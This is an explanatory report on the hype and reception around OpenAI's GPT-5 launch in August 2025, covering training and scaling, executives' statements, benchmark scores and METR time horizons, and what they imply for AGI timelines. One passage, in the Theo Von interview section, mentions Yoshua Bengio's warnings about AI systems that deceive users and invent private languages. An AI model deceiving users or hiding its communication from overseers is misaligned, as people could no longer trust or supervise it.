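# Expectations for GPT-5 and the debate over AI timelines after its August 2025 launch

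## What GPT-5 was and why its name carried expectations

GPT-5 is a group of language models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 7 August 2025. The last whole-numbered version, GPT-4, had come out in March 2023. Between the two releases, people speculating about the next generation of AI used "GPT-5" as a stand-in for it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61*.

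Much of that speculation concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the cognitive work a person can do. In the field, a timeline is a forecast of when AGI or another stated milestone will arrive, usually given as a median date or a probability by a given year. People who followed timelines had been waiting for GPT-5 as a sign of how fast AI was progressing, and many treated its reception in August 2025 as evidence of that pace.

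### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the passage and repeating the calculation. Its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, store what it has learned, and the largest models probably have trillions of them. Analysts measure the size of a training effort by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the final training run.

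Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to make its predictions slightly better. OpenAI's staff also call this unsupervised learning. Post-training then shapes how the model handles requests. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent.

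Reasoning models come from a kind of post-training in which the developer uses reinforcement learning to teach a pre-trained model to write out a sequence of steps that leads to a correct answer (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors*). Much of their ability also comes from the computing power they use while answering, which researchers call test-time compute.

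Developers had usually spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs and results of AI development. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning techniques of late 2024 let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the old kind. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. Even a much smaller saving would have let OpenAI improve its models without making them larger, and until then the version numbers in the GPT series had followed model size.

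### What a whole number had meant

The belief that larger models are more capable rested on scaling laws, which first appeared in a 2020 OpenAI paper, according to Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. These are observed regularities, not laws of physics. As a developer increases a model's parameters, data and compute, its error in predicting text it has not seen (the test loss) falls by an amount researchers can estimate beforehand. They have no comparable formula for usefulness. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes a talk by OpenAI staff in which a speaker called the test loss predictable and said that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

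According to the same talk, each whole GPT number stood for about 100 times more training compute than the one before, which Epoch AI confirms from the historical record. The version number therefore rises by ½ × log₁₀ of the ratio between the new model's compute and the old one's, so a tenfold increase gives half a step. On the day GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave a similar reason for its name to Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, saying that the model sat where the company's projections put a 4.5.

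Users did not know about test loss, but they had seen what each whole-number version of GPT could do. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind the newsletter Understanding AI, describes GPT-2 as the first language model that could write coherent paragraphs on a wide range of topics, and GPT-3 as the first that people could direct to many different tasks by prompting, without retraining. GPT-4 was so far ahead that competitors took a year to catch up. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that companies including Duolingo, Khan Academy, Stripe and Morgan Stanley built GPT-4 into their products, whereas GPT-3.5 had been useful mainly as a proof of concept.

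People may remember these leaps as somewhat clearer than they were. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled a hackathon where participants looked for prompts on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5. Such prompts existed, but clear "slam dunk" examples were hard to find, according to his notes in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*. The comparison covers only the half-step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, not the whole jump from GPT-3, but it suggests that even the most celebrated launch looked less clear-cut at the time to people testing it closely.

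Limited computing capacity also made the pattern hard to continue. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so another hundredfold step would have required about 2 × 10²⁷. Even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have tied up around half of OpenAI's AI chips for three months, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which draws on estimates by Josh You of Epoch AI. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments. He calculates that making models a hundredfold larger every two years would require a company's computing capacity to grow tenfold every year, which he considers unrealistic. A three-year cycle would still require about fivefold annual growth.

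### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

Many people thought GPT-4's successor might appear as early as November 2023, Epoch AI notes, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, expected it around the middle of 2024. Before releasing it, OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini, which Epoch AI counts as the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. The full o1 followed in December. OpenAI had built o1 on GPT-4o, an existing model, so little of its improvement came from the earlier method of scaling up pre-training.

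Meanwhile, that recipe was running into trouble. OpenAI's next large pre-trained model was code-named Orion, and press reports in late 2024, summarised in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, described a far smaller gain over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had made over GPT-3. Google staff spoke of similar disappointment with the next version of Gemini. The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account on 20 December, in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024). According to the extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, each lasting months and costing around half a billion dollars in computing, and each time the model fell short of the researchers' hopes.

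Data was part of the problem. OpenAI's researchers had concluded that the public internet did not hold enough varied, high-quality text, and the company was hiring people to write new code and to solve mathematical problems with their reasoning spelled out. A thousand people writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce a billion tokens, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the estimated 13 trillion used to train GPT-4. These reports rest on unnamed sources, and OpenAI's account differed. Chen told Kantrowitz that stopping and restarting a run was normal for all the company's models and that OpenAI was seeing the same returns from scaling as before.

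OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, calling it its "largest and best model for chat yet" (*Introducing GPT‑4.5*, 2025). Kahn reported that it cost developers 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, and that early users found it worse than the smaller reasoning models at mathematics, coding and logic. Karpathy put its pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's. Epoch AI's database lists it at about three times, but marks the figure as low-precision. When developers disclose little, Epoch AI often infers compute from test scores, which would understate the compute of any model with disappointing scores.

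Chen and the disappointed users may both have been right. Chen was saying that GPT-4.5 performed as OpenAI had projected from earlier models. Users compared it with the other models available that month, which included o1 and several updates of GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow attributes the disappointment mainly to those intermediate releases, which hid the gain from pre-training alone.

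Two weeks before GPT-4.5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5 would combine several of the company's technologies in one system. In April he postponed it, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, and OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in the meantime. GPT-5 launched on 7 August, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4.

### What OpenAI released

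GPT-5 named a system of several models, whereas each earlier number in the series had named a single model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes its main parts as a fast model that answers most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router decides based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needs, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continuously trains the router on user behavior, including when users switch models manually. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical and safety document for the launch, lists each component beside the older model it succeeds.

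| Earlier model | GPT-5 component | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Fast answers to most questions |
| GPT-4o-mini | gpt-5-main-mini | Fast answers once a user reaches a usage limit |
| o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Step-by-step reasoning on harder questions |
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Reasoning once a user reaches a usage limit |
| GPT-4.1-nano | gpt-5-thinking-nano | A small, fast reasoning model for developers |
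| o3-pro | gpt-5-thinking-pro | The thinking model with extra parallel computation, sold as GPT-5 Pro |

GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI had offered, does not appear in the left-hand column and had no direct successor. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Because GPT-5 was a system of several models, a test score from August 2025 and a user's complaint from the same week may well concern different ones. OpenAI ran its launch evaluations at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. A free user who typed a quick question would usually have received an answer from the fast model, or from a mini model after reaching the usage limit.

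### Lee's case that the name went to the wrong model

*OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn't call it that* (Lee, 2025) came out eight days after the launch of GPT-4.5, and Lee returned to its argument when the real GPT-5 appeared. He held that GPT-4.5 was the model everyone had expected to be called GPT-5, since it was much larger than GPT-4 and trained with far more compute, but it performed so disappointingly that OpenAI gave it a smaller number. In his view, o1 had a better claim to the name because it was a dramatic improvement, and o3 then took the same approach further. By early 2025, he argued, OpenAI had to release something called GPT-5 but had nothing that matched what people expected, so it used the name to relaunch ChatGPT as a product.

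There is decent evidence that OpenAI originally meant Orion to be GPT-5. Two former employees told Kahn so, and Epoch AI thinks it likely. But Orion used ten times GPT-4's compute, which makes it a 4.5 under the numbering rule OpenAI says it follows. Perhaps the company hoped that better methods would make up for the further tenfold increase GPT-5 would need. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives would decide what counted as GPT-5 largely by gut feeling, which is compatible with both accounts.

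Lee's claim for o1 is strong if a generation means a leap that users can see, but fails if it means a hundredfold increase in compute. Until 2024 nobody had to choose between the two definitions, because each new whole-numbered version had met both.

His account also explains why people could disagree about how large an advance GPT-5 was. The Center for AI Safety judged that it was not a step change over o3 or competing systems, but that it looked like one compared with the GPT-4 of 2023. OpenAI had already released most of the improvement gradually, in the models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

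### What timelines forecast

*When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023), a question opened on the forecasting website Metaculus in March 2023, drew about 1,200 forecasters. The community's forecast eventually stood at 14 August 2025, and OpenAI resolved the question by announcing GPT-5 a week before that date.

Forecasters who use the word "AGI" often have different events in mind. Metaculus has a question on "weakly general AI", which arrives when one system passes a fixed list of tests. Other forecasters predict when AI systems will be able to do all the work of AI research and development without people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. These events could easily happen years apart. A system might pass every test on a list and still be unable to hold down a job, and a system that could run an AI laboratory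 would have mastered only one field, while OpenAI's definition covers most of the economy. A forecaster can therefore give 2028 for the first event and 2036 for the last without contradicting herself, and she does not necessarily disagree with a colleague who gives 2031 as a single date for AGI.

Forecasts of the same event can also report different kinds of date. Some people give the year they think most likely, while others give the median, the date by which they think the event has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Most forecasts allow for the possibility that AGI might take a very long time, which makes the median later than the most likely year. The safest comparison is between the same person's answers to the same question before and after the launch.

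How much GPT-5 should have changed such answers depends on why a forecaster expected AGI soon. In *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argued that anyone whose short timeline rested mainly on pre-training should lengthen it considerably if pre-training had stalled. Another replied that pre-training only has to scale far enough for reinforcement learning on top of it to produce a system that can automate machine-learning research.

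## What OpenAI's leaders said before and at the launch

Some of the expectations for GPT-5 came directly from OpenAI. Between March 2024 and the launch, Altman and his colleagues discussed the model in podcasts, campus talks, posts on X and a press briefing. They usually discussed AGI and the future of AI on the same occasions, and news reports often mixed up remarks about GPT-5 with remarks about these broader topics. Whether OpenAI overpromised therefore depends partly on which remarks were about GPT-5.

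### Remarks about the next model in 2024

Altman made the most specific forecast in March 2024, seventeen months before the launch, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he expected "the delta between 5 and 4" to be "the same as between 4 and 3" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). When Fridman asked about GPT-4's most impressive abilities, Altman replied that it "kind of sucks", and explained that people had marvelled at GPT-3 and now found it horrible.

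In the same conversation, Altman said he did not know when GPT-5 would come out. OpenAI would release "an amazing new model" that year, but he did not know what the company would call it, and many other important releases would come before anything in GPT-5's class. When Fridman remarked that OpenAI's launches felt like leaps, Altman answered that progress looked continuous to him. He said OpenAI had shown the public each version from GPT-1 onwards, instead of building in secret until GPT-5, to give people and institutions time to adapt. The goal was "not to have shock updates", he said, and if launches still felt like shocks, perhaps OpenAI should release GPT-5 in some other way.

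Altman expected a large gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 but wanted the public to see the improvement in small steps. OpenAI more or less did that with GPT-4o, o1 and o3. A listener who remembered only the "delta" would have expected GPT-5's launch in August 2025 to feel like GPT-4's in March 2023, the kind of jump Altman said he wanted to avoid. He also told Fridman that AI needed a way to think longer about harder problems and that OpenAI had not yet "cracked the code" on better reasoning. The company released o1-preview six months later.

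That spring, in a talk at Stanford University, Altman called GPT-4 "the dumbest model any of you will ever have to use again". According to Tom's Guide, he also claimed "a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter. The Decoder, an AI news site, quotes him as adding that GPT-6 would be a lot smarter again and that OpenAI was not near the top of the curve. He ranked the models but did not say how large the gaps between them would be, and o1 was arguably already much smarter than GPT-4 before GPT-5 existed. He was mainly arguing for releasing imperfect models early. If OpenAI built AGI "in a basement" without the rest of the world knowing, he said, it would be a bad neighbour.

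Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke at Dartmouth College on 8 June 2024 (Golec, 2024, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*). She compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and said that the next couple of years would bring "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks". The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields* reports that when her interviewer pressed for a date, she answered "A year and a half, let's say", which would have been about December 2025.

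Murati did not name GPT-5 in that answer, but Digital Trends presented it as a description of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The article also showed a post on X that rewrote her remark as a forecast about "the next gen, to be released in a year and a half". The post left out that the PhD level applied only to specific tasks, and it turned her guess about the state of AI into a release date.

Altman was more careful later that month at the Aspen Ideas Festival. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is tempering expectations for GPT-5*, he said "We don't know yet" when asked about the model, and that OpenAI still had a lot of work to do. He still expected a "significant leap forward", above all in reasoning and in avoiding silly mistakes that he said a six-year-old would not make. Windows Central, a news site that mainly covers Microsoft, reported this alongside another OpenAI executive's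 prediction that within twelve months people would find the then-current ChatGPT laughably bad.

### AGI in January 2025, a merger in February

In *Reflections*, a January 2025 post on his personal blog, Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He thought the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and said the company was starting to look beyond AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He did not tie the claim about AGI to a model or a date, but GPT-5 was OpenAI's next big model, and readers could easily assume the company would use that knowledge to build it.

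Altman described GPT-5 itself far more modestly in February. He wrote on X that the model would be "a system that integrates a lot of our technology, including o3", and that OpenAI would stop offering o3 on its own. Much of the post was about convenience. He said OpenAI's products had become too complicated and that he hated the menu of models as much as users did. Two weeks later he also played down GPT-4.5. Lee quotes him in Understanding AI calling it a "giant, expensive model" that "won't crush benchmarks".

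If OpenAI originally meant Orion to be GPT-5, as Kahn's sources said, then Altman probably had a much larger pre-trained model in mind when he made his March 2024 forecast to Fridman. Under the February plan, GPT-5 was instead a combination of parts, and he did not revisit how big a step it would be. When he postponed the launch in April, he explained on X that merging everything had proved harder than expected, but that OpenAI could make GPT-5 "much better" than it had first thought. The delay gave paying users nearly four months with o3 before GPT-5 came out.

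Early in 2025, Windows Central also reported that Altman doubted he would be smarter than GPT-5. The article repeated his "dumbest model" line from the Stanford talk the previous spring, and the site was still reprinting the line that August. Readers who saw it there in 2025 could easily have mistaken it for part of the launch campaign.

### The request for accurate expectations

On 19 July 2025, less than three weeks before the launch, Altman announced that an OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, according to a post by the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei that Willison reproduces. Altman called the work part of the company's "main push towards general intelligence". He wrote that OpenAI would release GPT-5 soon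 but wanted to "set accurate expectations". The mathematics model was experimental, he said, and OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of ability "for many months". Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduces most of Altman's announcement on its blog.

Altman's wording was imprecise, and some readers thought "experimental model" referred to GPT-5 rather than the mathematics model. HotHardware's *OpenAI Is Readying GPT-5 But It May Not Be The Breakthrough* read it this way and warned that GPT-5 might therefore perform unevenly. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's massive GPT-5 upgrade could be a lock for August* added a note clarifying that Altman meant the mathematics model, and Wei's own post confirms this.

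This was a real hedge, but it also signaled that OpenAI had something stronger internally. The Redwood Research page includes the inference that GPT-5 might lag well behind OpenAI's internal models. Anyone who accepted this had a reason, before the launch, to treat GPT-5 as incomplete evidence of OpenAI's progress.

### What Altman told Theo Von

Four days after that post, the comedian Theo Von released an interview with Altman on his podcast, *This Past Weekend*. They talked for an hour and a half at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, according to *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Several outlets then reported that GPT-5 had frightened Altman and that he had compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

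In This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025), Von asks Altman what he fears about AI. Altman answers that he had been testing GPT-5 that morning. He gave it a question someone had emailed him that he did not quite understand, and the model "answered it perfectly". He says he felt "useless relative to the AI", which was a weird feeling, but he "got over it quickly" because he was busy. The automatic transcript does not label the speakers, but it is usually clear who is talking.

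Later, when Von wonders whether people will end up working for the smartest thing in the room, Altman says that GPT-5 is "smarter than us in almost every way", then adds, "And yet, here we are". He argues that what people can do and care about still differs greatly from what AI offers, though this may not be true forever. He also hints at a product that will let users get a whole piece of software by describing it.

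The words that made the headlines mostly come from other parts of the conversation.

| Word or phrase | What Altman was talking about |
|---|---|
| "very fast" | The previous few months, after Von asked whether AI was moving too fast |
| "scared" | What heavy use of chatbots may do to people's mental health |
| "nervous" | Governments that may use AI as a reason for more surveillance |
| The Manhattan Project | How people who work on AI feel about what they have made |
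| "no adults in the room" | His discovery, as he grew up, that nobody knows where events will lead |

The Manhattan Project came up after Von described warnings by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, about systems that deceive their users and invent private languages. Altman replied that scientists sometimes look at their creation and ask what they have done. He cited the 1945 Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, and said that people working on AI have that feeling "in a very deep way". He then offered the transistor as a less dramatic comparison. He was talking about the discovery that had led to language models in general.

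TechRadar's *OpenAI's CEO says he's scared of GPT-5* and Windows Central both wrongly applied Altman's "feels very fast" remark and his Manhattan Project reference to GPT-5. American Bazaar also quoted him as saying that he felt "very nervous" in some testing sessions and "sort of felt like it was the Manhattan project". Neither phrase appears in his account of testing GPT-5 or in his answer about the Trinity test. eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* correctly linked the feeling of uselessness to GPT-5 and the Manhattan Project to AI development, as in the transcript.

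The headlines had some basis, because Altman told the GPT-5 story in answer to a question about his fears, but he was describing a moment of feeling outdone. These articles gave more attention to the comparison he never made than to his most inflated claim about the model, that it was smarter than people in almost every way.

### The launch briefing

On the eve of the launch, Altman posted a picture on X, without a caption, of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station in the *Star Wars* films. The post encouraged his followers to expect something enormous, though it made no claim that could be tested. Less than three weeks earlier, he had asked for accurate expectations.

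Altman told journalists on Wednesday, 6 August, that GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" and would have been nearly unimaginable at any other time in history, according to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*. Semafor reports that he called it the best model in the world for coding, writing and health care, among other things. He also said that it could create an entire piece of software "instantaneously". *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) sets this remark beside a demonstration in which an OpenAI researcher made an apparently working web application in under a minute.

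The PhD claim was broader than Murati's in 2024, covering "any topic" instead of "specific tasks". It also went beyond the company's own evidence. On an internal test of complex professional work in more than 40 occupations, OpenAI found GPT-5 comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases, and only when the model used reasoning. Free users, who would mostly get quick answers from the fast model, had even less reason to expect expert-level answers.

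Altman's claims about AGI were more careful. He called GPT-5 a "significant step" towards it. Windows Central's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman* has the longest version of his remarks, taken from Business Insider. He says that GPT-5 is "clearly a model that is generally intelligent", but that by most people's definition of AGI it still lacks "something quite important, or many things quite important". He gave the example of continual learning, saying that GPT-5 does not keep learning from new things it comes across after release. IEEE Spectrum and ScienceAlert report the same caveat in slightly different words.

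Krietzberg writes that Altman called GPT-5 "very A.G.I.-like". Windows Central reports that he was thinking back to the time of GPT-3 and described GPT-5 as "a significant fraction of the way to something very AGI-like". In the longer version, Altman places the model some way short of being very AGI-like, which fits the rest of what he said that day.

The caveat also rests on a different idea of AGI from the one in OpenAI's charter, which defines it by economically valuable work and does not mention learning. Milmo and Kerr (2025), in *'It's missing something'*, connect the two by suggesting that a system without such abilities cannot do a full-time job. That is plausible, though a company might get a lot of valuable work from a model that it retrains every few months. Altman did not name the other missing things, so a forecaster could not tell from the briefing whether they would take one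 year to supply or ten. The caveat is also hard to reconcile with his January post. A company can know how to build something it has not yet built, but "many things quite important" is a lot to be missing if OpenAI already knew how to build AGI.

When journalists asked about scaling, Altman said that scaling laws "absolutely" still held and that he saw "orders of magnitude more gains" ahead, though they would require an "eye-watering" amount of computing. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Kantrowitz that there was no reason to believe returns on pre-training were diminishing. Goldman presented GPT-5 as the latest product of this approach. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, however, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so the launch did not test what Altman said about much larger runs.

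### Did OpenAI overpromise?

OpenAI's leaders promised that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, reason better, make fewer silly mistakes, and combine the company's separate models in one system. On the eve of the launch, they also described it as an expert in every subject. None of them said beforehand that it would be AGI. They said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and that AI would reshape history, but they did not tie either claim to a specific model.

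Other people linked GPT-5 to AGI. A Windows Central writer admitted in August that he had expected OpenAI to declare AGI at the launch, based on the excitement about GPT-5 and reports that OpenAI might declare AGI early to cut Microsoft off from its technology. The Marketing AI Institute, a training company, had speculated before the launch about "whether or not we declare AGI this August". Altman had not explicitly encouraged this speculation, but he did not clearly rule it out until the briefing, and reporters published his denial only as the model came out.

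Lee wrote in Understanding AI that the leaps in earlier versions made disappointment inevitable, and that OpenAI had not done "anything in particular to hype up the new version". Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* puts more blame on the company. It says that while GPT-5 was running late, OpenAI's leaders, like their competitors, "kept upping the ante" on how golden the age of AI would be, and that their growing promises made the let-down greater.

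Krietzberg's interview with John Licato, a computer scientist at the University of South Florida, is good evidence for Lee's explanation. Licato thought GPT-5 was better than its predecessors but disappointing "given that it's the big version number", and said that OpenAI should have called it GPT-4.2. He had hoped for new hardware or much better handling of video. Altman had promised neither, so the number alone had raised Licato's hopes. OpenAI's two most deliberate statements of 2025 about the model, the February plan and the July request, also described something limited.

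Even so, Altman did make specific claims about GPT-5, and no one had more authority to make them. In March 2024 he said how large an improvement he expected it to be. Two weeks before the launch he called it smarter than people in almost every way, and the day before, he promised an expert in any topic. Axios is right that the claims escalated, but its own wording is about the golden age of AI, as was most of the grandest talk. Such promises may well have raised hopes for GPT-5, but listeners had to infer that they applied to the model.

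On balance, OpenAI did overpromise, though less than the headlines suggested and about different things. Its clearest overpromise was the PhD claim, which its own test results contradicted the same day. Altman's March 2024 forecast is a fairer basis for revising a timeline because it was a prediction about the pace of progress, although OpenAI later released the model he was describing under another name. People who pushed back their AGI timelines because GPT-5 was not AGI were correcting a belief that Altman had never stated and had expressly denied at the briefing.

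## What tests measured at the launch

On launch day, OpenAI published GPT-5's scores on about thirty benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Outside evaluators soon added their own results. These scores date from August 2025, and newer models have since beaten the best of them. Even at the time, how big an advance GPT-5 seemed to be depended on which earlier model people compared it with.

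### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) has the fullest list of test scores from the launch. All its GPT-5 scores come from the reasoning model at high effort. The table below compares some of them with the scores of o3 and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that does not reason step by step before answering.

| Test | Task | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
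| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported fault in a real code repository | 54.6% | 69.1% | 74.9% |
| Aider polyglot | Solve coding exercises by editing files | 52.9% | 79.6% | 88.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Answer questions from a US school mathematics contest | 46.4% | 88.9% | 94.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 66.3% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard questions from many academic fields | 5.4% | 20.2% | 24.8% |
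| FrontierMath | Solve original, very hard mathematics problems | not given | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| τ²-bench telecom | Handle customer-service requests using software tools | 34.0% | 58.2% | 96.7% |
| τ²-bench airline | The same, for an airline | 56.0% | 64.8% | 62.6% |

GPT-5 beat o3 on every test in OpenAI's list except the airline one, but usually by only a few points. The gap between GPT-4.1 and o3 was much wider on most tests. On AIME, o3 scored 42.5 points more than GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 scored 5.7 more than o3.

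o3 already scored near the maximum on some of these tests, which makes point gains misleading. GPT-5 made about half as many mistakes as o3 on AIME, a bigger improvement than the 5.7-point gain suggests, but it failed only about a fifth fewer problems on SWE-bench Verified. On FrontierMath, where o3 left plenty of room for improvement, GPT-5 solved about two-thirds more problems. The largest gain in the table was on the telecom test, but GPT-5 scored slightly lower than o3 on the airline version of the same benchmark, so a single score from the list is weak evidence of general ability.

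GPT-5's lead over other companies' models was much smaller. That same week, Anthropic had reported 74.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 scored 74.9 per cent, a lead equivalent to about two problems. OpenAI had also left out 23 of the benchmark's 500 problems because they did not run reliably on its systems. GPT-5's score on all 500 could have been anywhere from about 71.5 per cent, if it had failed all 23, to about 76 per cent, if it had solved them all. OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly, and said that the same prompt did not help o3. All this is weak evidence for Altman's claim that GPT-5 was the best coding model in the world. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a replacement.

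GPT-5 also needed less computation to reach its scores. On SWE-bench Verified it wrote 22 per cent fewer tokens than o3 and made 45 per cent fewer calls to outside tools. A table of scores doesn't show this kind of progress, which users notice as faster responses and lower prices.

### Factual errors

OpenAI ran its models with web search on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, and reported that GPT-5's answers were about 45 per cent less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. It also reported that when GPT-5 reasoned first, its answers were about 80 per cent less likely than o3's to contain one. Users cannot tell from these relative figures how often GPT-5 was wrong.

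OpenAI also reported absolute rates. It asked the models, without web search, open-ended factual questions, then had another language model look up each claim and mark it true or false. On FActScore, a public benchmark, 2.8 per cent of GPT-5's claims were false, compared with 23.5 per cent of o3's. On the concept questions from another benchmark, LongFact, the rates were 1.0 per cent for GPT-5 and 5.2 per cent for o3.

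But o3 was unusually error-prone. GPT-4.1 got 6.7 per cent of its claims wrong on FActScore and only 0.7 per cent on the LongFact concept questions, slightly better than GPT-5. Much of the improvement therefore corrected a problem that had appeared with OpenAI's recent reasoning models. The correction was still valuable. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 still answered confidently 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. But forecasters who took the 80 per cent figure as the pace of progress in reliability would have overestimated it, because the comparison was with o3.

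### The ARC-AGI puzzles

A company chooses which of its own results to publish, so tests by outsiders deserve more weight. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, which are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who attempted the private tasks of the first version scored 97 and 98 per cent. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, the foundation kept only tasks that at least two untrained members of the public had solved.

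GPT-5 trailed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on both versions of ARC-AGI. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 65.7 per cent, against the roughly 68 per cent that The Decoder gives for Grok 4. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 9.9 per cent against Grok 4's roughly 16 per cent. GPT-5 was cheaper to run, at $0.51 per task on ARC-AGI-1 compared with about $1 for Grok 4. On ARC-AGI-2, Grok 4 cost $2 to $4 per task. GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2 was a clear improvement on OpenAI's previous best, o3's 6.5 per cent, but still far below what people score.

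Grok 4, another company's model, had already scored higher than GPT-5 on these puzzles. This matters for timelines because AGI forecasts concern the best system anyone can build, whereas many people treated GPT-5 as a measure of the whole field.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Once models score close to 100 per cent on an ordinary benchmark, it can no longer show improvement, and few tests hard enough for GPT-5 would have been useful for measuring GPT-3. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, devised a measure that covers a much wider range of ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

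The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Longer ones include finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and making a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster (eight hours). They paid experienced professionals to attempt the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's length. For 21 tasks without usable timings, they estimated the length themselves. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

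The last step is to fit a curve to those results. If *t* is a task's length and *h* is the model's time horizon, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers choose the *h* and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever the value of β. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 137 minutes would succeed on 80 per cent of 34-minute tasks and on 20 per cent of nine-hour tasks.

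Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A model is on trend if its horizon is about as long as this doubling time implies for its release date. Several forecasters extrapolate the trend to estimate when AI will automate software work or AI research, so they had been waiting for GPT-5's figure in particular.

At the launch, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated GPT-5's time horizon at "around 2 hours and 17 minutes." Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

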